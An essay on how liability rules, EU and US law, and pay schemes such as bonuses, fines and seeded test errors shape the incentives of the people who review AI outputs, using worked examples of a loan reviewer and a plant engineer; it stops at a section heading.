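# Liability and Pay as Incentives for the People Who Oversee AI Systems

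## Who oversees AI systems and what they stand to lose

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person supervises it and can change what it does or its consequences. Banks, hospitals, employers and governments rely on this oversight. The system scores, drafts or recommends, and a person checks the result before it takes effect or audits it afterwards. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check, approve, stop or audit an AI system, from a clerk who reviews its output to a government inspector. A stake is whatever the overseer gains or loses depending on how the oversight turns out, such as money, a job, a licence, a reputation or, occasionally, their liberty. Many rules rest on the assumption that people check better when they have more at stake. This is plausible, but it depends a good deal on who the overseer is and what they can do.

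### A loan reviewer and a bad output

A bank, for example, might buy a credit-scoring model from an outside developer. The model recommends approving or refusing each application, and a reviewer on the bank's staff confirms or overrides the recommendation. Suppose the model attributes another man's unpaid debts to an applicant with a similar name and recommends refusal. The reviewer could open the credit file and see the mismatch, but she confirms the refusal without checking, and the applicant loses the flat he was about to buy.

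The reviewer will most likely face no consequences. A refused applicant never gets to repay, so the bank won't notice the mistake unless he complains. If he does, and a manager traces the decision to her, she may get a warning, lose part of a bonus or, at worst, lose her job. She is very unlikely to have to pay him anything. The bank has more to lose. In the EU, data protection law lets the applicant claim compensation from a company that handles his data unlawfully, and lets the authorities fine that company. The developer is answerable mainly to the bank, under a contract that often caps what the developer owes.

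Suppose the model makes the opposite mistake by overlooking real debts and recommending approval. The reviewer confirms, and the borrower defaults eight months later. The bank has lost money and has a record that she confirmed the approval. She was equally careless both times, yet only the wrong approval is likely to have consequences for her. A reviewer who realizes this has a reason to refuse every doubtful applicant. That would be a defensive decision, one made to protect the decision-maker from blame rather than to get the best result.

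### The stakes and who carries them

Liability is a person's or company's legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty for it. In negligence, someone who owes another person a duty of care must pay if they took less care than a reasonable person would have and harm resulted. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove the harm and its cause but not carelessness, so even someone who was careful must pay.

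Employers also answer for the wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. The employee usually remains liable too, but victims sue the party with money and insurance, and employment law often stops the employer from passing the bill down. German courts spare employees the cost of slight carelessness at work. California's Labor Code obliges employers to cover the losses that staff incur in doing their jobs. Such a promise or duty to pay what another person owes is an indemnity, and it leaves the loan reviewer with almost no stake in damages, whatever her liability on paper. (Economists have modelled how best to split the bill among developer, employer and overseer.)

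Criminal liability is harder to shift to someone else, because nobody else can serve the sentence. It generally requires intent, recklessness or, for some offences, gross carelessness, not just an ordinary lapse. In the licensed professions, a disciplinary body can suspend or strike off a member, which may be a far greater loss than any fine.

Employers can also pay a bonus for a result. They can defer part of someone's earnings for some years and cut it if a problem comes to light, or use a clawback to recover money they have already paid. Deferred pay and clawbacks suit work like lending, where a bad decision may take years to show.

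| Overseer | What they check | What they typically stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or reviewer | Single outputs, often hundreds a day | Job, bonus; damages only rarely |
| Professional who signs, such as a doctor or lawyer | Single outputs that go out under their name | Licence, reputation, a malpractice claim |
| Executive or compliance officer | Error rates, complaints, staffing and targets | Bonus, deferred pay, a ban from the industry, in some sectors prosecution |
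| Outside auditor | Documents and samples, much of it from the client | Fees, reputation, accreditation, damages |
| Regulator | Company filings, inspections, incident reports | Career and reputation; the law usually shields officials from personal claims |

The reviewer sees individual errors most closely but has the least control over her working conditions. An executive decides how many files she must review each day. If the bank gives her 200 files in seven and a half hours, she has two and a quarter minutes for each. A larger penalty for her would not give her more time per file, but the same penalty for the executive might, because the executive can reduce the number of files.

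Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a related distinction between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, for instance, a designer watches for drift in the model's performance and retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold roles in more than one of these layers. When the researchers applied their scheme to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. A rule that attaches liability or pay incentives to "the overseer" must therefore specify which person it means.

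### What EU law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. It splits the duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it at work. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring, employment decisions, education and the administration of justice among the high-risk uses.

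Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances require, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

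Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking it against other evidence. It grows with the machine's reliability. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, and that after a long run without bad consequences this can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not by itself show whether the clinicians made more errors with the AI than without it.

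Neither article places a duty on the individual reviewer. The penalties in Article 99 apply to "operators", which in the Act means providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, not the person operating the machine. Fines for breach of these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms. A deployer can be an individual, so a doctor in sole practice could be both the deployer, with the legal duties that brings, and the overseer. The bank's loan reviewer is only an overseer, so a fine affects her only through the bank's response to it. The bank might respond with discipline, better training or a lighter caseload, but it may prefer to add paperwork.

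Outsiders can also inspect paperwork more easily than anything else. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads Article 14 as requiring that the human be able to override the system, not just be present. The European Commission takes a similar position in draft guidelines, where adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. But an inspector sees only that the bank appointed a reviewer and sent her on a course, which is weak evidence that she would notice if the debts in a file belonged to someone else.

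Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the delay was meant to have technical standards and other support ready before the rules apply. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a related duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

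High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs its scoring model in mid-2027 and makes no significant changes to the design could remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not cover compensation for victims. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the victim's burden of proof. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme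 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so in October 2025. The withdrawal made little difference to the loan applicant, because a recital excluded cases where the AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision. The recital reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace to a person than any other. That may be optimistic, since it can be hard to establish what a reviewer looked at in two minutes a year earlier.

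The new Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* brought that date forward by one day. The directive makes economic operators, including software developers, strictly liable for damage that defective products cause to natural persons. Courts can order disclosure, and can presume the defect or the causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could use the directive against the developer, but the refused borrower could not, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It gives the overseer no new stake in either case.

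### Negligence and AB 316 in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14, and many claims over a harmful AI output fall under state negligence law. Courts decide after the harm whether the defendant took reasonable care, whereas Article 14 lists in advance what an overseer must be able to do. If a bank's reviewer never opened a loan applicant's file, that could be good evidence that the bank did not take reasonable care. But a negligence claim is unlikely to help the applicant, because American courts generally refuse damages for purely financial loss between strangers. He would more likely rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers errors in credit files, or, if he suspected discrimination, on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, both of which apply mainly to companies.

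California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new duty of care and leaves other defences available, including disputing causation or foreseeability and arguing that someone else was at fault. A developer could most obviously blame the customer's reviewer, who was shown the output and approved it. By preventing companies from blaming the AI, the law may make it more attractive to blame the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

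### When a stake can change anything

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change the output or its effects. The second is epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to tell that something is wrong and how to fix it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow through, which exhaustion or a dull enough job can prevent. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

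A personal stake mainly affects the last of these conditions, fitting intentions. If the reviewer has the credit file, the time and the authority but is unwilling to make the effort, the prospect of losing a bonus may get her to open the file. Effort will also improve her knowledge if the file contains the answer. But if the bank never gives her the file, or its software ignores her overrides, no penalty will help. Sterz and colleagues point out that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the AI Act, which regulates actions. The Act therefore concentrates on the conditions that a stake cannot supply and contains little about the one that it might. That division makes some sense, because without the other three conditions a stake only exposes the reviewer to punishment.

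Gaube and colleagues break the conditions down further. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she is able to act and whether the action is feasible, given the effort, delay, expense and damage to her reputation it would involve. These burdens affect incentives because an overseer weighs them against the penalty for missing an error. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. A reviewer with a bonus for speed and a small chance of a reprimand for error already has an incentive to accept outputs without checking them carefully.

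Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and observe that some automated systems include people only as a formality, with no provision for their judgment. Oversight is perfunctory when a reviewer approves something without examining it. This can happen because the reviewer is lazy or because the process gives a diligent reviewer nothing to examine. Giving the reviewer a personal stake in the outcome would change their behavior only in the first case.

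Incentives also require that someone can trace a failure to the overseer, although effective oversight itself does not. The bank can trace a default to the loan reviewer but usually cannot trace a wrongful refusal, so she has a stake in avoiding only the first kind of mistake. Her stake is weaker if she shares the file with another reviewer or if the error surfaces after she has left the bank.

It is uncertain whether accountability improves or worsens oversight. Sterz and colleagues define it as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and list it as both a help and a hindrance. It may make overseers more attentive and better informed. It may also add stress, and an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because she doubts she could defend changing it. They present this as a hypothesis from psychology and did not run an experiment to test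 it.

### Compared with what, and measured by which errors

Testing whether a stake improves oversight requires comparing overseers who have it with similar overseers who don't, under the same workload and with the same tools. Reforms rarely allow such a clean comparison. A bank that starts to discipline reviewers after a scandal, for example, will probably retrain them and change the software in the same month. Whether the stake is worth having also depends on how well the AI system would do with no reviewer, and on what the bank could get for the same money from a second reviewer or a smaller caseload.

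Which errors overseers are penalized for matters as much. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and in the most demanding version they also count the harm that human intervention adds. As an invented example, suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything lets through all 20 errors. The bank then threatens to dismiss her for missed errors, and she starts to override 100 recommendations, 15 of them bad and 85 good. Missed errors fall from 20 to 5, but wrong decisions overall rise from 20 to 90. The threat did good only if a missed error does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a needless override, and the bank is unlikely to agree on that with the applicants whose sound loans she refused.

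## Economic models of the effort to check a reliable machine

A threat of dismissal gets a loan reviewer to open files only if it outweighs the effort of opening them. Economists have modelled that comparison, and their models explain why oversight tends to become more expensive as AI systems improve. The overseers in these models weigh only effort against money, without conscience or professional pride, so the figures below show how large a stake would have to be if it were the reviewer's only reason to check.

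### The price of a check

Suppose c is the smallest sum a reviewer would accept for the time and tedium of checking a file properly. The AI's recommendation is wrong with probability p, the AI error rate. A proper check catches an error with probability q, and without a check she catches none. Her stake S is how much more money she ends up with if she catches an error than if she misses it.

A check changes what happens to her only if the AI was wrong and she notices, which has probability p × q. On average, then, the check brings her pqS and costs her c. She checks only if

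S ≥ c/(pq).

Let c be $2 and q be 0.8. The smallest stake that gets her to check is then as follows.

| AI error rate (p) | Checks per error caught | Smallest stake if the bank traces every missed error | Smallest stake if it traces one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 0.001% | 125,000 | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |

The stake grows as errors become rarer, because what a reviewer gains from catching one error has to make up for the effort of all the checks that found nothing. At an error rate of 0.001 per cent and 200 files a day, a reviewer who checks every file waits almost three years, on average, between catches.

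How often missed errors are traced to the reviewer matters as much as how rare errors are. A penalty that reaches the reviewer for only one missed error in five has to be five times as large to have the same effect as one that always does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on bonuses for AI agents, contains the same arithmetic. There, the smallest bonus that induces effort is the cost of the effort divided by the product of the strength of verification and the improvement that effort brings. As verification weakens towards zero, the required bonus grows without limit.

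A bank should want its reviewers to check a file only when the expected harm prevented is at least the cost of the check. A check prevents a harm H with probability pq, so H must be at least c/(pq), the same threshold as before. At an error rate of 0.001 per cent, a $2 check is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least $250,000 of harm. A reviewer who bore the whole harm herself would check exactly when checking was worthwhile. A reviewer may check too little when the harm is large, most of it falls on somebody else, and her own stake is a small fraction of it.

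In that case a better AI can produce worse results. If the reviewer's stake is fixed at $100, she checks as long as the AI's error rate is at least 2.5 per cent. With an AI that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, she checks everything, and errors get through in 0.6 per cent of cases. If the bank upgrades to an AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, she stops checking, and errors get through in 2 per cent of cases. Without her checks, the bank would need an AI with an error rate below 0.6 per cent to do better than it did with the old one. Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse results because people working with it put in less effort.

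### Why a fine and a bonus do the same work

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a slightly different choice. A person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the task herself. A correct result earns her a reward γ, a wrong one costs her a penalty β, and solving the task costs effort λ. Write P_AI for the probability that the AI is right and P_H for the probability that she would be right on her own. Accepting is then worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β to her, and solving is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. Comparing the two gives the acceptance rule. She accepts the AI's answer when

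P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is a discount, the amount of accuracy she will give up to avoid the work. If the effort costs $2 and the reward and penalty add up to $20, the discount is ten percentage points, so a reviewer who would be right 90 per cent of the time on her own accepts any AI that is right at least 80 per cent of the time. If the total rises to $200, the discount shrinks to one point. She may know these probabilities exactly, so this overreliance involves neither automation bias nor ignorance.

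The rule depends only on the sum of the reward and the penalty, because someone who is right instead of wrong gains the reward and avoids the penalty. A $20 bonus with no fine, a $20 fine with no bonus, and a $10 bonus with a $10 fine all produce the same behaviour. The rule is another form of the stake formula. If checking raises accuracy by pq, the reviewer makes the effort when the sum γ + β is at least λ/(pq).

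Holstein and colleagues regard the discount as a misalignment and propose to remove it with a further bonus, θ, for people who solve a task independently and get it right. The discount disappears when θ = λ/P_H, which is $2.22 a file in the example. This bonus doesn't rise as the AI improves, because the bank pays for her own correct work whether or not the AI was wrong. But the bank has to be able to tell independent work from copying. It is also doubtful that the discount should always be zero, because when a wrong decision does little harm, it is sensible to accept a slightly less accurate AI to save her time and effort. The discount is a problem to the extent that γ + β is less than the harm of a wrong decision.

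The same calculation appears in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which also counts the effort that follows a check, since a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. If the effort of redoing it outweighs the stake times her chance of getting it right, she is better off not finding the error, however easy the check is. Employers therefore have a reason to make corrections easier as well as checks.

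Workers in this model also differ in how well they check, and checking is worthwhile only for those above a certain skill level. That level rises as the AI becomes more reliable. In the paper's example, the AI is right 65 per cent of the time. If that rose to 99 per cent and nothing else changed, errors would be 35 times rarer, and a worker would have to be 35 times as good at checking for it to be worthwhile. If all workers have the same stake, the weaker checkers therefore stop checking first as the AI improves. Some of them would have served their employer better without AI, because they leave to it work that they would otherwise have done carefully.

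Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 cases with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. Working with the AI took the clinician about a third less time. On the model's assumptions, the clinician caught roughly 9 per cent of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases can't establish much, and the researchers offer it as an illustration of method, but the result fits the theory's prediction that working with the AI saves time and slightly reduces accuracy.

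### Risk, and the wage for a dangerous job

The acceptance rule treats people as indifferent to risk, and it starts once they already have the job. Both simplifications flatter the fine.

Suppose the bank fines its reviewer for every error she misses and sets the fine at the minimum that keeps her checking. She misses one error in five even when she checks every file. Because the minimum fine rises in inverse proportion to the error rate, her expected fines are 50 cents a file at any error rate. At 200 files a day over 220 working days, that comes to $22,000 a year.

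At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the $22,000 consists of about nine fines of $2,500, a predictable deduction from her salary. At 0.001 per cent it consists of roughly an 8 per cent chance each year of a $250,000 fine, although she has done everything the bank asked. The average is the same, but few people would think of these as the same job. To fill either post the bank has to add $22,000 to the salary, and to fill the second it has to add a good deal more, because most people will pay to avoid a small chance of ruin. (If she doesn't have $250,000 she is judgment-proof, and the last part of the fine has no effect on her.)

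A bonus avoids the recruitment problem but leads to less checking than a fine of the same size. People who dislike risk value a rare large prize at less than its average payout, and people generally feel a $2,500 loss more strongly than a $2,500 gain. But a fine requires a higher salary, so which is cheaper overall depends on how much risk the reviewer will tolerate.

### The contracting paradox

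Employers can rarely impose fines this large. They mostly have to rely on pay that never falls below zero, and they often see only whether the final decision was right, not whether anyone checked it.

Under those conditions, bonuses become extremely expensive. If the bank pays the reviewer for every file that turns out to be correct, the bonus still has to be $2,500 at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, because her pay must differ by that much between a correct file and an incorrect one. But almost every file is correct whether she checks it or not, so she would collect the bonus 99.9 per cent of the time without opening a file. The bank therefore pays $2,500 on nearly all of her 200 files a day to obtain $2 worth of effort on each.

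Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Pay that depends on accuracy has to rise in inverse proportion to the AI error rate. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, rational managers may respond by delaying adoption of the better system, dropping the human and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. They may do this even where a person and an AI together would give the best outcome.

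The paradox is weaker for some AI systems than for others with the same error rate. Bastani and Cachon find that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a credit model makes 10 errors in 1,000 files. If the errors could be anywhere, p is 1 per cent and the stake must be $250. If all 10 fall among the 50 applicants with foreign credit histories, and the reviewer knows this, p is 20 per cent for those files and zero for the rest. A stake of $12.50 is then enough to get her to check those 50 files. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or repairing its output. He also argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help. In the formula, software that halved the effort of a check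 by putting the two conflicting names side by side would also halve the required stake, at any error rate.

These calculations assume that the reviewer knows p. A reviewer who believes that the AI errs once in 1,000 files, when the true rate is once in 100, needs a stake of $2,500 when $250 should have been enough. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study such misperceptions in a model where workers divide limited time among projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a more capable AI raises total output, because they move the time they save to other projects. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. Overrating is therefore worse for the employer. Correcting workers who underrate the AI can even reduce profits, since they put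 in extra care that the firm wanted but wasn't paying for. An honest briefing about error rates would help with a reviewer who trusts the AI too much, but it may lead one who trusts it too little to stop checking.

### Pay that depends only on accuracy

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) examine whether a more ingenious pay scheme might avoid the paradox. In their model, effort varies continuously and the employer can't see it, so pay depends on which final answers were correct. The model covers payment per correct answer, random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target, and payment for agreeing with other workers.

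Their first theorem covers risk-neutral workers under linear schemes, where each correct answer adds a fixed amount to pay. To sustain any given level of effort, expected pay must be at least a constant divided by p because, as in the bank example, extra effort improves accuracy only in the fraction p of cases where the AI was wrong. The payment per unit of accuracy therefore has to grow as 1/p, and the employer makes that payment on nearly every task.

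The second theorem covers any scheme in which more correct answers never reduce pay. Expected pay still grows without limit as p falls, though the guaranteed growth is much slower. The value of that pay to the worker must be at least a constant times the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.001 per cent, 1/p grows 5,000-fold, but its logarithm grows just under fourfold. The proof shows that, at accuracy x, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least a constant divided by 1 − x. Adding up these rates as x approaches 1 gives the logarithm.

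This result is strong, but it has two gaps that matter in practice. The first is that pay in the theorems depends on whether the final answer was right, but not on whether the AI was wrong. An employer who knows both can offer a bounty for each confirmed catch. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent the bounty must be $2,500, but the bank pays it only once in 1,250 files, so the average cost is $2 a file, however rare errors become. To confirm catches, the bank needs to investigate only the files where the reviewer overrode the AI. The drawback, again, is that the reviewer may dislike risk. If a prize must be four times as large to be worth twice as much to her, the average cost again grows as 1/p.

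The other gap is that the proof requires a single pay schedule to sustain effort at every error rate. A bank that knows its error rate can fit the schedule to it. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it could pay a prize for every run of 1,000 files without a mistake. A reviewer who checks nothing has a 37 per cent chance of a clean run, and one who checks everything has an 82 per cent chance, so a prize of about $4,450 is enough to make $2,000 worth of checking worthwhile. This costs the bank about $3.60 a file instead of $2,500. But the run has to lengthen as the AI improves. At 0.001 per cent it would be 100,000 files, which is more than two years of one reviewer's work. The bank would have to establish that every one of those decisions was right, and a careful reviewer would still have nearly a one in five chance of getting nothing.

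So required pay does not necessarily become extremely large. But the schemes that avoid this use prizes so rare, or so dependent on auditing old decisions, that they would be hard to run with real employees.

### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution that doesn't rely on the AI's natural errors. With probability ρ on each task, the employer forces the AI's output to be wrong. The employer knows the right answers to these seeded tasks and pays a bonus b whenever the worker corrects one. The worker doesn't know which tasks are seeded, so she has to treat every task as if it might be.

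In the reviewer's calculation, ρ replaces p, so she checks if the bonus is at least c/(ρq). With 2 per cent of files seeded, that is $2/(0.02 × 0.8), or $125, whether the AI errs once in 1,000 files or once in 100,000. On average, she sees four seeded errors in her 200 files each day, catches 3.2 of them and earns $400, which equals the cost of her effort on 200 checks. The AI error rate is also absent from the paper's continuous version, in which she raises her effort until ρ times the value of the bonus, times the extra detection from a little more effort, equals the extra cost of that effort.

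An employer that seeds half as often must double the bonus, which leaves the average payment unchanged. It can choose frequent small bonuses or rare large ones, but more frequent seeding means that staff review more files that produce no real decision. A bank would also have to make sure that seeded recommendations never took effect, so that no applicant was refused because of a test.

Seeded errors work only if the reviewer cannot tell them from ordinary files before she makes the effort to check. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy in bulk but may produce unnatural errors, or reuse the AI's real past mistakes, which look natural. The second method becomes harder as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.001 per cent, one reviewer's 44,000 files a year contain fewer than one real error on average. Old errors may also come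 from an earlier version of the AI and have little in common with the current version's errors.

The scheme still works, though less well, if the reviewer can identify some of the seeded errors. Her incentive to check a file that seems ordinary depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a seeded error. Yin and colleagues simulated workers for whom that probability was 80 per cent of the true seeding rate, and the scheme performed somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives they compared it with. In the bank example, the same reduction would mean raising the bonus from $125 to about $156. If she can identify every seeded error at a glance, she knows the other files contain none, and no bonus will make her check them.

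Airports have used seeded errors for years, in a practice called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's luggage, and the screener is told immediately whether she spotted it. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through other items or because no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a purse. The figure was 8 per cent for threats inside bags and 65 per cent for threats among loose items in trays.

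If reviewers at the bank recognised 34 per cent of its seeded errors without effort, the bonus would have to rise to about $188. At 65 per cent it would have to rise to about $350. Those increases are tolerable, and the real ones might be smaller. The screeners in the study described only 14 per cent of the images as artificial in general, even though they knew that every image contained a planted threat and had time to look for flaws. Some planted threats, such as a gun on top of a purse, are also easy to spot for reasons unrelated to their being fake. Easily recognised threats are a more serious problem for measurement. Screeners at the airport caught 88 per cent of the planted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think that this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. They consider the rate more useful for comparing screeners with one another, since those who do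 well on planted threats also do better in certification tests.

The airport case differs from the theory in what the screener stands to lose. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, so seeded errors can be used to penalize screeners as well as reward them. Seeding may also help apart from incentives. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, partly because they become more willing to answer "nothing there". In the formula, q therefore falls along with p, and the required stake grows even faster than in the table. Seeding makes targets less rare, which should raise q again.

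A reviewer can also game a bonus for seeded errors when the decision is yes or no. She could override all 200 recommendations without opening a file, correct all four seeded errors, and collect $500. The model of Yin and colleagues excludes this, because workers in it never change a correct answer to a wrong one. A bank would have to either charge for needless overrides (about $3 each would remove the profit) or pay the bonus only if she also identified what was wrong in the file.

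The scheme has stronger support in theory than in evidence from real people. Yin and colleagues applied it to real survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80 and 70 per cent respectively, but they simulated the workers who labelled the data and had them respond to incentives as the model prescribes. In another simulation, the employer overestimated how much workers valued the bonus, and effort fell to between a quarter and three quarters of the planned level. Effort never fell to zero because it can shrink gradually in the model. Opening a credit file is closer to all or nothing, so if the check really costs the reviewer $3, the reviewer won't do it for a bonus of $125.

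Employers who can observe checking can also pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues add such a reward to their model and find that more workers verify the AI's output and fewer do worse than they would have without the AI. The reward does not depend on the AI error rate either. But if a bank pays workers to open files, they will open them but may not read them.

### Pay for speed and the design of jobs

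Overseers usually have other duties besides checking. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying more for performance on those parts draws effort away from the rest. This can do so much damage that a flat salary works better than any bonus.

Files per day are easier to count than careful reading is to measure. If skimming a file takes half a minute and checking it properly takes two and a half, the reviewer could skim four more files in the extra time each check takes. If the bank pays 50 cents a file for speed, a check costs her $2 in lost bonuses on top of $2 in effort. This doubles her c and every stake in the table. Dropping the speed bonus could therefore achieve the same improvement as doubling the penalty for missed errors, probably at less expense. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work, so that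 one person does the easily measured tasks and another, on a steadier salary, does the rest. A bank could do this by having some people clear the queue and others examine doubtful files.

Employers may instead redesign the job so that nobody checks carefully. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) starts from the observation that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. This widens the gap in effort between the two, and this gap is what an employer has to pay for.

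In an invented example, a sound decision is worth $100 to the bank and a bad one is worth nothing. Careful work always produces a sound decision, careless work does so 90 per cent of the time, and the worker has no better offer elsewhere. Before the AI arrives, she needs $5 a file to make up for the effort of careful work and $4 for careless work. The bank must pay $10 for each sound decision to get careful work, because carelessness saves her $1 of effort but carries a 10 per cent chance of losing her pay. The bank keeps $90, more than the $86 it would keep on average by paying $4 for careless work. The AI reduces the amounts she needs to $4.50 and $1. Carelessness now saves her $3.50 of effort, so the bank would have to pay $35 for careful work and would keep $65. If it pays $1 for careless work, it keeps $89 on average. The bank therefore stops paying for careful work. The worker loses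 the $5 a file she used to earn beyond what made up for her effort, and the bank makes $1 a file less than before.

This can happen even if neither the worker nor the bank wants it. Once the worker can use the AI on her own initiative, her old pay of $10 is no longer enough to keep her careful, and the bank has to respond. Fahn and colleagues describe the jobs that disappear as those built on discretion, verification and responsibility for quality, which fairly describes an overseer's job.

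Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, start from a similar point but reach a better result for workers. In their model, a better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer must pay more to keep her from shirking, and AI can raise both her pay and the demand for people like her. In the bank example, if careless work with the AI succeeded 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, the pay needed for care would rise from $35 to $350. A bank would not pay that to review a $100 decision, but an investment firm might pay many times that to have someone examine a $50 million trade.

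## Economic models of who should pay for a missed error

An investment firm pays for careful checking because it loses its own money on a bad trade. Many missed errors injure outsiders instead, and then legal rules must determine who pays. The overseer who approved the output is the obvious candidate, but her assets may be worth far less than the cost of the harm she could have prevented.

### Overseers who cannot pay

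In a hypothetical chemical plant, an engineer approves valve settings that an AI recommends. A wrong setting would cause an explosion and $10 million of harm to the neighbours. The AI errs once in a million recommendations, a proper check catches 80 per cent of errors, and each check takes effort she values at $2. On average a check prevents 0.000001 × 0.8 × $10,000,000, or $8, of harm, so she ought to make it. But if she owns only $200,000, that is the most a court can take from her. The check then saves her an average of 0.000001 × 0.8 × $200,000, or 16 cents, so she skips it.

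The engineer is judgment-proof, meaning she owns too little to pay for the harm she may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a person treats any liability above her assets as if it were equal to them. In the paper's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Raising the damages for the explosion to $100 million would therefore leave the engineer's 16 cents unchanged. She would need to own $2.5 million for the check to be worth her while.

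Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, an engineer who checks carefully still pays for the one error in five that her check misses. Under negligence she pays nothing if she checked properly, so checking removes all of her expected liability instead of four-fifths of it. The wealth she needs for liability to make checking worthwhile falls from $2.5 million to $2 million, provided that a court can establish afterwards whether she checked. Shavell notes that prison can deter people who have no money but is costly for society. In this example, the engineer would also have to dread the sentence as much as losing $2.5 million.

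### Making the employer pay

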